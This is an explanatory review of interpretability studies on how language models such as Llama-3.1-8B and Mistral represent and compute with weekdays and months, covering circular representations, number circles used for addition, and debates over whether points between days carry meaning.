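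Reading a clock is a useful parallel. Someone who sees that it is ten o'clock and wants to know the time in five hours might picture the hour hand turning through 150°, or might add 10 and 5 and subtract 12 to get 3. If somebody secretly moves the hand to eleven beforehand, both methods give four o'clock. The different answer shows that the person looked at the clock, but not which method they used.

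The same holds for a language model. Suppose a model is asked which day is two days from Monday, and Monday's point on the circle is replaced with Friday's, at 205.7°. A model that rotates adds 102.9° and reaches 308.6°, which is Sunday. A model that converts angles into numbers divides 205.7 by 51.4 to get 4, adds 2 to get 6, and also answers Sunday. A model that recognises Friday and looks up the answer in a memorised table of 49 entries would answer Sunday too.

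The angle sweep cannot distinguish these methods either. Suppose the angle is set to 190°, between Thursday and Friday, and the task is to add two days. A model that rotates the angle reaches 292.9°, which is nearest to Sunday. A model that uses numbers reads the angle as 3.7, rounds it to 4 and adds 2, which also gives Sunday. The two methods agree at every angle because each duration turns the circle by a whole number of days, so rounding before the shift gives the same result as rounding after it. Changing the day in the SAE's plane doesn't distinguish them either, because it sets the same angle in a different way.

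The interventions could not have shown whether the model rotates around a circle or adds ordinary numbers, because they all change the day at its own token, before the model copies it to the end of the prompt. They change an input to the calculation and observe the output. Telling the two methods apart requires looking at the intermediate steps at the last token, where the model combines the day and the duration. If the model rotates, the answer's position on a weekday circle should be present there by the time the model has worked out the answer, whereas if it adds, there should be a sum that can exceed seven, which it then converts into a day.

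Engels and colleagues found a circle representing the answer at the last token, and suggested that the models may therefore use a method based on rotation. Feucht and colleagues traced the calculation in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the model uses ordinary addition instead.

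## Tracing the computation: rotation or ordinary addition?

Engels and colleagues had good reason to suggest that language models might rotate the representation of the day around a circle. Small transformers trained from scratch on modular addition solve it by adding angles, and in Mistral the answers to weekday questions also lie on a circle.

### Small networks that add angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums as training data. At first the network memorised these sums and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it became almost perfect on the rest too.

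The trained network gives each number n an angle wn, where w is a multiple of 360°/113, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. To add a and b, it uses two identities from school trigonometry:

- cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
- sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer. This method is now called the "clock" algorithm. On any one circle, some wrong answer lies only 3.2° from the right one and scores almost as high, so the network uses five circles with different values of w. The wrong answers that score almost as high differ from circle to circle, so the right answer has clearly the highest total when the network adds the five scores.

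A formula with just these five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues deleted the five frequencies, and improved slightly when they deleted all the others.

On the weekday circle, Tuesday is at 51.4° and adding three days is a turn of 154.3°. The first identity gives 0.623 × (−0.901) − 0.782 × 0.434 = −0.901 and the second gives −0.434. The point (−0.901, −0.434) is at 205.7°, which is Friday. "Three days after" is a fixed rotation and therefore a linear map, but a model that has to handle any duration must multiply the day's coordinates by the duration's, which no linear map of the two inputs can do.

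Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described a way to avoid this multiplication. They trained small networks to add modulo 59 and found that some of them simply average the two points. If E(a) and E(b) are the points for a and b, the average is

½(E(a) + E(b)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The averages of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to determine which line the average is on. The lines divide the disc into slices, hence the name "pizza". The factor in front can be negative, which puts the point on the far side of the centre, but an MLP can easily correct for this by taking an absolute value.

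The pizza method fails when the two points are opposite each other. On a clock face, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, even though their sums differ. Extra circles help here too. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three, it got 91.4%.

Later work disputes how different the two methods are. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the inputs to the neurons of a given frequency lay on a flat disc, as the pizza method predicts. They conclude that the pure clock does not arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds one method behind both, an approximate version of the Chinese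 remainder theorem. Roughly, each circle narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and the circles together leave only one. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still describes modular addition as composing rotations, and argues that a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113 first converts the problem into addition.

This dispute matters little for calendar questions. On every account, the small networks use circles that fit the modulus they were trained on, so adding that modulus (113 or 59) returns to the same point. A language model that treated the calendar the same way would use circles on which adding seven days or twelve months returns to the same point.

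### A circle for the answer in Mistral

Engels and colleagues looked for such a circle at the last token of the prompt, where Mistral produces its answer. The top principal components there showed no circle, so they removed the influence of the two inputs first:

1. Fit the activations for all 49 weekday problems as a sum of one vector for the starting day and one for the duration.
2. Subtract the fitted values.
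3. Apply PCA to what is left.

Every starting day is paired with every duration, so each answer occurs once for each starting day and once for each duration. A circle representing the answer averages to zero for any fixed starting day or duration, so subtracting these averages leaves it intact. In layer 25, the remainder formed a very clear circle of answers.

The same kind of regression helped locate where the model computes the answer. For the most influential attention units before layer 25, adding the answer to the regression explained almost nothing beyond what the starting day and duration already explained. Attention therefore seems to deliver the two inputs to the last token, and the MLPs combine them. Engels and colleagues suggested that the late MLPs might use the clock or pizza algorithm, but did not test this.

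The circle itself is weak evidence for that suggestion. By the last layers, the activation has to favour one weekday over the other six. If the output vectors for the weekdays form a circle, as we would expect from word statistics, the answers will lie on a circle however the model computed them.

### Heads that count, and numbers in base ten

Other research had already suggested that models treat months as numbers. The attention part of a layer consists of several units called heads, each with its own fixed matrices. In *Successor Heads* (2023), Gould, Ong and colleagues searched for heads that turn an item in an ordered series into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "first" into "second". They tested eight series, including numerals, days, months and letters. They counted a head as a successor head if, for more than half of all the items, it favoured the correct next item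 over the others in the same series. They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2.

A successor head advances an item with a single matrix. Such a matrix exists for almost any arrangement of seven points, so successor heads are not evidence of a circle. One head can advance days, months and numbers, which is more informative because it suggests a shared code for an item's position in its series.

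Gould and colleagues examined this code in Pythia-1.4B. They trained a method to split the vector for a word such as "February" into a part for its position (second) and a part for its series (months). Joining the position part of one word to the series part of another gave the right word for every pair in their test set. The method also worked for most Roman numerals, which they had left out of the training data. For example, the position from "III" and the series from "January" gave "March".

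The model appears to represent positions in base ten. An SAE trained on these words learned ten features, one for each last digit. The feature for 2 is active on "2", "32" and "172", but also on "second", "twelve" and "February". A probe trained only on numerals to predict the last digit was right for 94 of 102 items from the other series.

Swapping one of these features for another changed the head's output as predicted in 53% of cases for months, counting only swaps to a higher digit, but did not work for weekdays. So the evidence that models treat calendar words as decimal numbers was better for months than for weekdays from the beginning.

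Models also seem to use base ten when they add ordinary numbers. A Fourier feature of period T stores a number n as the angle 360°n/T, on a circle where counting starts again after T steps. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) found components with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in GPT-J, an older open model. It also reports that removing the long-period components from the MLPs caused errors of 10, 50 or 100, which left the last digit correct. When the short-period components were removed from attention instead, all the errors were smaller than 6. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) also found that GPT-J places numbers on circles, and Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reproduces their plot.

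### Where Llama combines the month and the duration

Llama-3.1-8B could thus use either the calendar's own circle or the decimal circles to answer a calendar question. In May 2026, Feucht and colleagues published a study of which circles it uses. They asked the model about months, weekdays and hours on the 24-hour clock, with durations of up to two full cycles, and compared these questions with plain sums such as "6+8=". For durations of up to one cycle, the model answered 97% of the hour questions correctly, 92% of the weekday questions and 82% of the month questions.

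Most of the errors came from questions whose answer runs past the end of the cycle. The table covers all durations, with Monday and January counted as the first items.

| Task | Accuracy when the answer falls before the end of the cycle | Accuracy when it wraps round |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 100% | 60.6% |

A circle has no beginning, so a model that rotates should answer "four months after November" as accurately as "four months after January". Long durations, which always wrap past the end of the cycle, explain part of the accuracy gap between questions that wrap and those that don't, but most of the errors on durations within one cycle also came from questions that wrap. This pattern suggests ordinary addition but doesn't prove it, because a model might also rotate less accurately past December if its training text contained fewer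 examples of doing so.

To find where the calculation happens, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search. This method learns a small subspace of the activation that carries one chosen piece of information, such as the starting month. If R is a matrix whose columns span the subspace, h is the activation in one prompt and h′ the activation in another, the intervention replaces h with

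h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh)

This replaces the subspace's contents in the first prompt with those from the second and changes nothing else. For example, the first prompt might ask which month is two months after April, and the second which month is six months after October. If the subspace holds the starting month and nothing else that affects the answer, the first answer changes from June to December, which is two months after October. Training adjusts R to produce such changes as often as possible, and R is then tested on separate pairs of prompts.

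At the last token, just before the layer 18 MLP, copying either the starting point or the duration gave the predicted answer in 93% to 99% of tests on the three calendar tasks. Just after that MLP, the success rate for copying the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower. From there on, copying a different subspace transferred the whole answer in 85% of tests for months and 98% for weekdays. The layer 18 MLP therefore seems to use the starting point and the duration to produce something that determines the answer. The answer also appears at this layer in plain addition.

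Feucht and colleagues then looked for the calendar circle with the same kind of probe Engels and colleagues had used. They found it at the token for the day or month in many successive layers. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the model had already determined the answer at layer 18.

That timing is consistent with a circle that is only part of the output. But this probe uses only the top five principal components, and in Mistral the two inputs obscured the answer's circle in PCA. The probe could have missed a circle at layer 18 for the same reason, so the case against rotation needs other evidence.

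### Telling 2 from 14

"One month after January" and "six months after August" both lead to February. A model that rotates around the month circle would end at the same point for both questions, while a model that adds would get 1 + 1 = 2 for the first and 8 + 6 = 14 for the second. Feucht and colleagues looked for this difference by copying the answer between calendar questions and plain sums.

They first copied contents from sums to calendar questions. With contents from "6+8=", the model should answer a question about months with "February", whatever the question originally asked. At layer 18, copying produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three calendar tasks. For months, it succeeded about as often as the model correctly answers unaltered questions.

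Copying in the other direction shows the sum before the model turns it into a month. Contents copied from "six months after August" should make a prompt such as "a+b=" produce 14. Over 60% of these tests gave the predicted sum, counting outputs that were 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model leaves out the hundreds digit in calendar questions because the sums are always small. The copying never made the model more likely to name a month.

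Most importantly, questions with the same answer but different sums gave different numbers. March can come from a sum of 3 or 15, and the addition prompt received 3 in one case and 15 in the other. Both sums have the same position on the month circle, so that position could not have carried the difference. This is much stronger evidence against rotation along the calendar circle than the failure to find one with a probe.

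The experiment also explains many of the wrong answers. Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong, for example. When Feucht and colleagues copied activations from questions like this into addition problems, the correct sum (here, 10 + 20 = 30) appeared in 63% of tests. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

### How the model holds the number 14

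Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain addition to recover the sum's angle for every period up to 150. The probes worked reliably for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The same probes, without retraining, showed circles with these decimal periods at layer 18 on the calendar questions.

For "six months after August", the numbers are 6 and 8. The table gives their angles on four of the circles. On each circle, the two angles add up to the angle for 14, the sum of the two numbers, minus any full turns.

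| Period | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Angle of the sum | Some numbers with that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4, 9, 14, 19 |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 4, 14, 24 |
| 20 | 108° | 144° | 252° | 14, 34 |

Llama does use rotations, but on circles that represent numbers. To add six months to August, it turns the point for August by 216° on the circle of period 10 and by 108° on the circle of period 20. Twelve steps do not lead back to the start on the circles of period 5, 10 or 20. On the month circle, with January at 0°, August is at 210°, and adding six months is a turn of 180°, which leads directly to February at 30°. On the number circles, the result is 14, which the model still has to convert to February.

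The first three circles cannot separate 14 from 4, so they cannot distinguish February from April. The circle of period 20 can, because it places 4 at 72° and 14 at 252°. A circle of period 100 could in principle distinguish all the sums alone, but its steps are only 3.6°, so a small error would give a neighbouring number. The short periods probably make the result more precise. When Feucht and colleagues deleted the two neurons that handle the period of 2, probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring answers, which are odd when the right one is even and vice versa.

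Those two neurons belong to a set of 28 in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of its neurons. Feucht and colleagues selected them because their output directions overlapped strongly with the subspace that holds the answer in plain addition, using a threshold they chose by eye. Each neuron in this MLP takes two weighted sums of the activation, passes one through a fixed curve, multiplies the two results and adds the product to the residual stream along its own output direction. The MLP can therefore multiply its inputs, as the clock's identities require.

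In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one factor responds mainly to the starting point and the other to the duration. In one period-5 neuron, for example, the first factor is active when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second is active for durations such as one, six or eleven hours. No single neuron gives the answer, but the outputs of the neurons for each period add up to a vector that points roughly at the correct angle on that period's circle.

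Feucht and colleagues tested the set by zeroing its outputs, and then by keeping it and zeroing the rest of the layer's MLP. The calendar figures are for durations of up to one cycle, and differ slightly from the earlier figures for months and hours.

| Task | Unaltered | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 in that MLP | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
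| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution on all four tasks. Accuracy without them stays well above chance, so the model must have other ways to reach some answers. Feucht and colleagues also think they missed neurons with long periods, because keeping only the 28 caused errors mostly in sums of two large numbers.

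They also used the addition probes to steer the model, by setting the angles on the number circles to those of a different sum. In "four months after March", for example, changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Averaged over many prompts, steering worked on all four tasks, but its success varied from prompt to prompt. It mostly failed for "three months after January" and worked well for "seven months after January".

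Steering also required enlarging the circles to ten times their natural size. Goodfire, where some of the researchers work, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. Steering at that scale shows that later layers treat these directions as numbers, but it is weak evidence that the circles determine the answer at their normal size. The copying experiments are better evidence of that, because they insert values that the model itself produced for another prompt.

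### Weekdays are harder to explain

Unlike months, weekdays have no obvious numbering, since some calendars start on Sunday and others on Monday. When Feucht and colleagues copied from weekday questions into addition, the model behaved as if Monday were 5, with outputs consistently four higher than expected with Monday as 1. They found this shift after seeing the results, but it then predicted reasonably well what happened when they copied in the opposite direction.

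For steering, the most consistent numbering had Saturday as 0, which the researchers could not fully explain. It may be the same as the numbering with Monday as 5, which makes Saturday 10. They steered weekdays only on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, where 0 and 10 have the same angles. On those circles, targets from 0 to 6 are indistinguishable from sums of 10 to 16, which run from Saturday to Friday.

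Another problem is that the short periods give some sums the same angles on all three circles even though their answers differ. If Monday is 5, one day after Monday gives 6 and seven days after Friday gives 16. These sums have the same angles, but the first answer is Tuesday and the second is Friday. Llama gets most weekday questions right, so it must have other information that distinguishes such sums. Feucht and colleagues say they are confident that the addition neurons help with weekday questions, but do not claim to understand how the model numbers the days.

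### How this fits the earlier interventions

Engels and colleagues changed the day's position on the circle before information about the day reached the last token, where Llama-3.1-8B does its addition. Both sets of results make sense if the model takes the day from its position on the circle, treats it as a number, adds the duration and converts the sum back to a day.

If the slightly older Llama 3 8B adds in the same way, it can evidently get the number from the weekday plane alone, since the interventions replaced the rest of the activation with its average.

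The calendar circle is therefore involved at the beginning and end of the process, and the arithmetic in between uses number circles. Word statistics can produce the calendar circle without any arithmetic, so its presence does not imply that the model uses it to add. Goodfire suggests that training favours reusing one addition mechanism for several tasks because a model has a limited number of parameters. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiments do not test it.

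### Other models, and the step from 14 to February

Feucht and colleagues traced the mechanism only in Llama-3.1-8B and warn against assuming that other models share it. Some of its components are more widespread. Gould and colleagues found last-digit features in several families of models, and GPT-J has number circles with decimal periods. But a model can have number circles without using them for the calendar. Mistral, where Engels and colleagues found the circle of answers, could still use rotation. Copying Mistral's answers from weekday questions into plain sums would be a good test, since only a model that adds should distinguish a sum of 2 from a sum of 9.

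All the questions in the study count forwards. To find the month four months before July, the model might subtract four months or add eight. "How many months are there from July to September?" gives both months, and the answer is the duration, so the mechanism would have to work differently.

The study also leaves open how Llama turns 14 into February. The model might subtract 12 from any sum above 12, or it might have learned separately which month goes with each sum. Its accuracy on months is 100% for sums up to 12, 68% for sums from 13 to 24 and 31% for sums from 25 to 36. A general rule for subtracting 12 should also help with questions such as "What is (6 + 8) mod 12?", but Llama does worse on those than on calendar questions, even when the sums are equally small. This makes it somewhat more likely that Llama learned each pair separately, although it may have a rule that it applies only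 to months.

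## Steering and continuity: do the points between the days mean anything?

A rotation can turn the weekday circle through any angle, but only seven angles take weekdays to weekdays. If Monday is at 0° and Tuesday is at 51.4°, a turn of 25.7° moves Monday to an unnamed point halfway between them. That point might represent midnight, or uncertainty about which of the two days is correct. It might also represent nothing, in which case the circle is just a line that researchers drew through seven separate points.

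*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) summarises Modell and colleagues' theory that if a concept and its representation match continuously and one-to-one, they have the same topology, meaning that their parts are connected in the same way. Under this theory, the representation should be an unbroken loop if the concept is time, which runs through the week without a break, but seven separate points are enough if the concept is only the seven names.

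Gupta and colleagues set two conditions for calling the circle continuous. Ordinary inputs should produce activations on the arcs between the days, and those activations should affect the output as an intermediate value would.

### Evidence for a continuous circle

In their first plots, Engels and colleagues saw the days clustered at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbours. To test whether other phrases would fall in the gaps, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". They projected the activations from layer 30, near the end of the model, onto the plane of the plain weekday names. "Very early" moved each day towards the day before, and "very late" moved it towards the day after. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results. Engels and colleagues concluded that the circle reflects a continuous notion of time.

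This evidence is only a plot. They did not try phrases unrelated to time or check whether moving a day by the same amount changes the model's behavior. Their angle sweep placed the day between its usual positions, but they recorded only the top-scoring answer, so the sweep could not show whether different positions within one day's slice have different meanings.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, looked at how the probabilities of all seven days change along the way. They worked with Llama-3.1-8B and built their curve as follows:

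1. Ask all 49 questions of the form "What day is two days after Monday?" and record the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32.
2. Average the activations of the seven questions that share an answer, which gives one point per day.
3. Reduce the activations with PCA and fit a smooth closed curve, a periodic cubic spline, through the seven points.
4. Fit a second curve to the model's outputs, treating each output as eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other words.

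For the second curve, they measured the distance between two outputs p and q by

d(p, q) = (1/√2) ‖√p − √q‖

which is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs that share no likely word. The outputs form a loop too, because when the answer is Friday, most of the leftover probability goes to Thursday and Saturday.

For weekdays, Wurgaft and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the two curves, but 0.89 when they measured straight through activation space instead. For months, the figures were 0.89 and 0.53. However, this comparison doesn't involve running the model at any point between the days. Any two loops through seven evenly spaced points in the same order have nearly proportional distances along them, whatever happens between the points.

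In the steering experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues ran the model on activations between the days. For each pair of days, they moved the last token's activation from one day to the other in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the curve, probability passed from each day to its neighbour in order. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the work, shows the route from Monday to Friday passing through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle it sometimes went mostly to words that are not days.

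The ideal heptagon helps explain the difference. The point halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 of a radius from the centre, where no day scores much higher than any other.

To put a number on this, Wurgaft and colleagues took the output p at each step, found the nearest point q on the output curve, and added up

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

over the 50 steps. A low total means that the outputs stay close to those the model gives without any intervention. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. For months it was 0.36 and 1.09.

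The comparison could also have been unfair because steering along the curve changes only the principal components that the PCA kept (up to 64), while straight-line steering replaces the whole activation. This should matter little for weekdays, because the activations from 49 prompts can differ from one another in at most 48 dimensions.

Wurgaft and colleagues also tested the opposite direction, choosing a series of outputs along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce them. The search started from a straight line and used no information about the curve in activation space, but the path it found bent towards that curve. The curve accounted for 77% of the variation in the path (R² = 0.77), compared with 42% for a straight line.

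These experiments are good evidence that the curve is a better route between days than the straight line, but much weaker evidence that the points along it have meanings of their own. Halfway between Monday and Tuesday, the output divides its probability between "Monday" and "Tuesday", and no third answer appears. By layer 28 the model has nearly finished computing its answer, and the last step turns scores into probabilities smoothly, so blending the activations for two unrelated answers at that stage could well produce a smooth change too.

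One of their own results suggests that greater uncertainty about the day corresponds to a different circle rather than a position between two days. In the larger Llama-3.1-70B, they used durations of up to 20 days, which make the model less certain of the answer, and averaged short and long durations separately. Each group of durations formed its own circle, and the circles were stacked roughly like a cylinder. Steering around the circles for the first three groups still moved through the days in order, but the probabilities were more spread out in each successive group.

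### How much depends on the curve?

Outside groups have tested parts of this. *CLT features sharpen the cyclical day of week manifold* (2026) reports the same loop in Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, but with very uneven spacing. The gaps between neighbouring days ranged from 4.6% to 25.4% of the loop's length, where even spacing would give 14.3%, so equal distances along the loop do not correspond to equal stretches of time. It did not test steering.

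Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAxBench*, compared ways of making a model mention a concept while it answers unrelated requests. For the weekdays, one method drew random points from the whole of a closed curve like that of Wurgaft and colleagues, including the arcs between the days. Several others drew points from a flat subspace around the average day, without keeping to any curve. A language model graded the answers on how well they mentioned days, varied the days, read fluently and did what the request asked, and these grades were combined into a score out of 2.

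| Model | Points on the curve | Points in flat subspaces | Asking for days in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.93 | 1.76–1.84 | 1.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.71 | 1.75–1.81 | 1.86 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 1.73 | 1.70–1.72 | 1.80 |

The curve did best on one model and fell behind the flat subspaces on another, so a point doesn't have to lie on the curve to make a model's output mention days. The benchmark cannot show whether the arcs between the days mean anything, because it counts an answer that mentions Monday as a success wherever the point came from.

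### Steering near the input

Gupta and colleagues published their challenge in October 2026. They built the curve in the same way, but moved the day's representation at the weekday's own token in layer 2, so that nearly all of the model came after the change. They used 20 ordinary sentences, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", each with all seven days. They avoided calendar questions in the main experiment because those call for a day as the answer, which might itself make the response look discrete. Where they measured the output, weekday names had 73.9% of the probability in calendar questions and only 2.1% in the ordinary sentences.

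If the original activation is a, the average for the prompt's own day is c, and σ(u) is the chosen point on the curve, the new activation is

x = a + σ(u) − c

As u moved round the circle at a constant speed, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly on the arcs between days. This contrast grew from layer to layer. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother response.

The same happened with Wurgaft and colleagues' own calendar questions. Steering the weekday token at layer 2 produced steps, while steering the last token at layer 28 produced a smooth change. The two studies intervened at different places, so their measurements do not contradict each other. The smoothness that Wurgaft and colleagues observed comes from steering at the end of the model.

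Gupta and colleagues then measured sensitivity directly. Their method builds on the activation plateaus that Shinkle and Heimersheim described in *Activation Plateaus* (2025). When researchers gradually move an activation from one input's value to another's, the later layers often barely respond for most of the way, then change suddenly. Activations from real inputs tend to lie on the flat stretches, so low sensitivity at a point may be a sign that the model normally produces it.

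Gupta and colleagues measured sensitivity with the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each number in the layer 28 activation changes with each number in the layer 2 activation. They calculated its overall size at 56 angles and 17 distances from the centre of the circle. In Llama, sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day. The low regions continued outwards beyond the circle like the spokes of a wheel, which gave the paper its title.

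The next table gives the sensitivity between the days divided by the sensitivity at the days, for small changes in different directions.

| Direction of the change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the circle | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction unrelated to the days | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

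The top row shows the most striking result but also the least surprising, because moving along an arc changes one day into another, and any model that tells the days apart has to respond somewhere along the way. The other rows are better evidence that the arcs are unusual places for an activation to be, but the differences in those rows are modest in Llama and Mistral and absent in GPT-2 XL.

A model that stored time continuously would also produce steps if its later layers rounded to the nearest day. The steps show that the later layers sort positions into seven days. Whether the early layers represent anything finer depends on which positions inputs can produce there. Gupta and colleagues tested this separately, and only in Llama.

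### Time of day

The test used sentences of the form "It was 9 pm on Monday", with 22 clock times and all seven days. If the circle represented time continuously, 24 hours would span 51.4°, and the points for each day should have spread over most of that angle.

The days moved in the right direction, as in Engels and colleagues' plot, but by at most 6.3°, whereas the gaps between days are 44° to 60°. If each gap represents 24 hours, 6.3° is about three hours. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the days by similar amounts. The original plot had no such comparison, so its shifts may not have reflected time.

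Llama does represent the time of day, but in a different direction from the weekday circle. The first principal component of these activations varied almost exclusively with the time of day, and the weekday circle lay in the second and third. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation between clock times was outside the weekday plane.

Gupta and colleagues tested which of these the model uses by giving it sentences that stop just before a time, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". They calculated the average hour it predicted, counting 625 ways of writing a time. Moving the day halfway to its neighbour along the circle changed that average by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. If the halfway point meant midnight, the average should have changed by many hours.

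They also took the difference between activations for late and early times and removed the part that runs along the circle. They scaled what remained to the same length as the move along the circle and added it. This shifted the predicted hour by 1.8 hours in the early direction and 1.1 hours in the late direction, while a random vector of the same length shifted it by less than 0.03 hours. So steering could change the predicted time of day on these prompts, but the move along the circle did not.

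This is the strongest result in the paper, because it tests the most natural interpretation of the arcs and includes a comparison that worked. But the result is for Llama, and the plot it casts doubt on came from Mistral.

### Uncertainty between two days

A point between Monday and Tuesday could also mean "either Monday or Tuesday". Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five degrees of preference ranging from "always" on the first day and "never" on the second to the reverse. They combined these with every pair of days, in both orders, and 32 endings to make 6,720 sentences. They read the activation at the full stop, after the model has processed both days.

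As the sentence favoured one of the two days less strongly, the activation moved inwards along that day's spoke. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the circle's radius. The angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed. Once the sentence favoured the other day, most activations lay along that day's spoke, and moved outwards as the sentence favoured it more strongly.

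Some undecided sentences have activations near one day and some near the other, so an average over all of them would fall between the two days, where few activations lie. Anyone who plots only averages could easily mistake the two clusters for a continuous path. Gupta and colleagues avoided this by separating the clusters first.

Five other ways of expressing doubt, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern. But the spokes for neighbouring days are too close together for the clusters to separate cleanly, so the result is least clear for the most important arcs, those between one day and the next.

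### Ordinary text

The arcs might represent something other than time of day or uncertainty that nobody has thought of. With the web excerpts that Gupta and colleagues collected, we can look for a meaning without choosing one in advance. After they subtracted the shift that the surrounding text gives to all seven days, the points formed seven clusters, with few points in between.

Subtracting the average of the seven days could not have hidden a rotation. Turning the circle about its centre moves Monday and Thursday in nearly opposite directions, so the average stays where it was and the turn remains visible after subtraction. The circle's orientation stayed much the same from one excerpt to the next. If excerpts about late evenings, for example, had turned every day 20° forward, the clusters would have smeared into arcs. The steady orientation makes it unlikely that the model often uses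 the arcs between the days, though it doesn't rule out rare texts that put a day there.

### Limits, replies and a contrasting case

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the high sensitivity between days might partly reflect the curve they chose. They used the same kind of spline as Wurgaft and colleagues, which interpolates between the days without any data from there. A model could have a continuous path from Monday to Tuesday that the spline doesn't follow. Gupta and colleagues reply that this would be a reason to distrust fitted curves. That is fair, but it would also leave open whether the days are discrete.

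Moving round the circle greatly changes the output scores of the weekday names, even in sentences where a weekday is a very unlikely next word. When Gupta and colleagues removed the names from the output, the sevenfold pattern became weaker but did not disappear. The words whose scores followed it most closely were not weekday names, and their output vectors were no more similar to those of the weekdays than random words' were. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the names amplify the pattern without fully explaining it.

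They are also cautious about using sensitivity as a measure, because researchers do not yet know what causes activation plateaus or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies activations that real inputs produce. The tests of time, uncertainty and web text do not depend on this measure, so they are stronger evidence than the map of spokes.

As of early December 2026, neither of the groups whose interpretation the paper disputes seems to have published a reply. Engels, Michaud and Thomas Fel (one of Wurgaft's co-authors) commented on a draft of the paper, but that does not mean they agree with it.

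Weekdays may also be an unusually discrete case, since language has seven names for them and no common words for the points between. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) tested models that process both images and text, using series of 11 images that change gradually, for example from yellow through orange to red. The representations also moved gradually, along a straight line between the two end concepts. Neural networks can therefore represent points between concepts, but the images in this test showed those points, and text rarely names a point between two days.

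### What this means for relations

The parallelogram model fails whether or not the points between the days have a meaning, because the proof that no single offset can represent "the next day" uses only the seven days. A rotation by 51.4° takes each day to the next in either case.

Only the seven rotations by multiples of 51.4° have a known meaning in Llama. Calling "the next day" a rotation describes how the seven weekday points map onto one another, but it gives no reason to expect that rotating by half the angle means "twelve hours later".

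Llama's activations hold the hour in one direction and the day in a separate plane. To answer a question such as "what day is it 36 hours after noon on Monday?", the model would have to advance the day each time the hours run past midnight. Nobody has traced how it does this or checked whether it does so reliably.

The empty arcs between the days also weaken the case that the weekday circle is an irreducible feature, because points there would have lowered its mixture index. The days still need at least two dimensions to keep their circular order.

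## Consequences for methods that look for single directions

Many tools for studying language models rely on the assumption that a concept or relation corresponds to one direction in activation space. Weekdays and months violate that assumption, but this affects some tools much more than others. For example, a detector for Friday still works well, but no single steering vector can shift each day to the next.

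### Offsets and steering vectors

Given pairs of consecutive days, the usual steering vector for "the next day" is the average representation of the second days minus that of the first days. Over the whole week this difference is zero, because both averages cover the same seven days.

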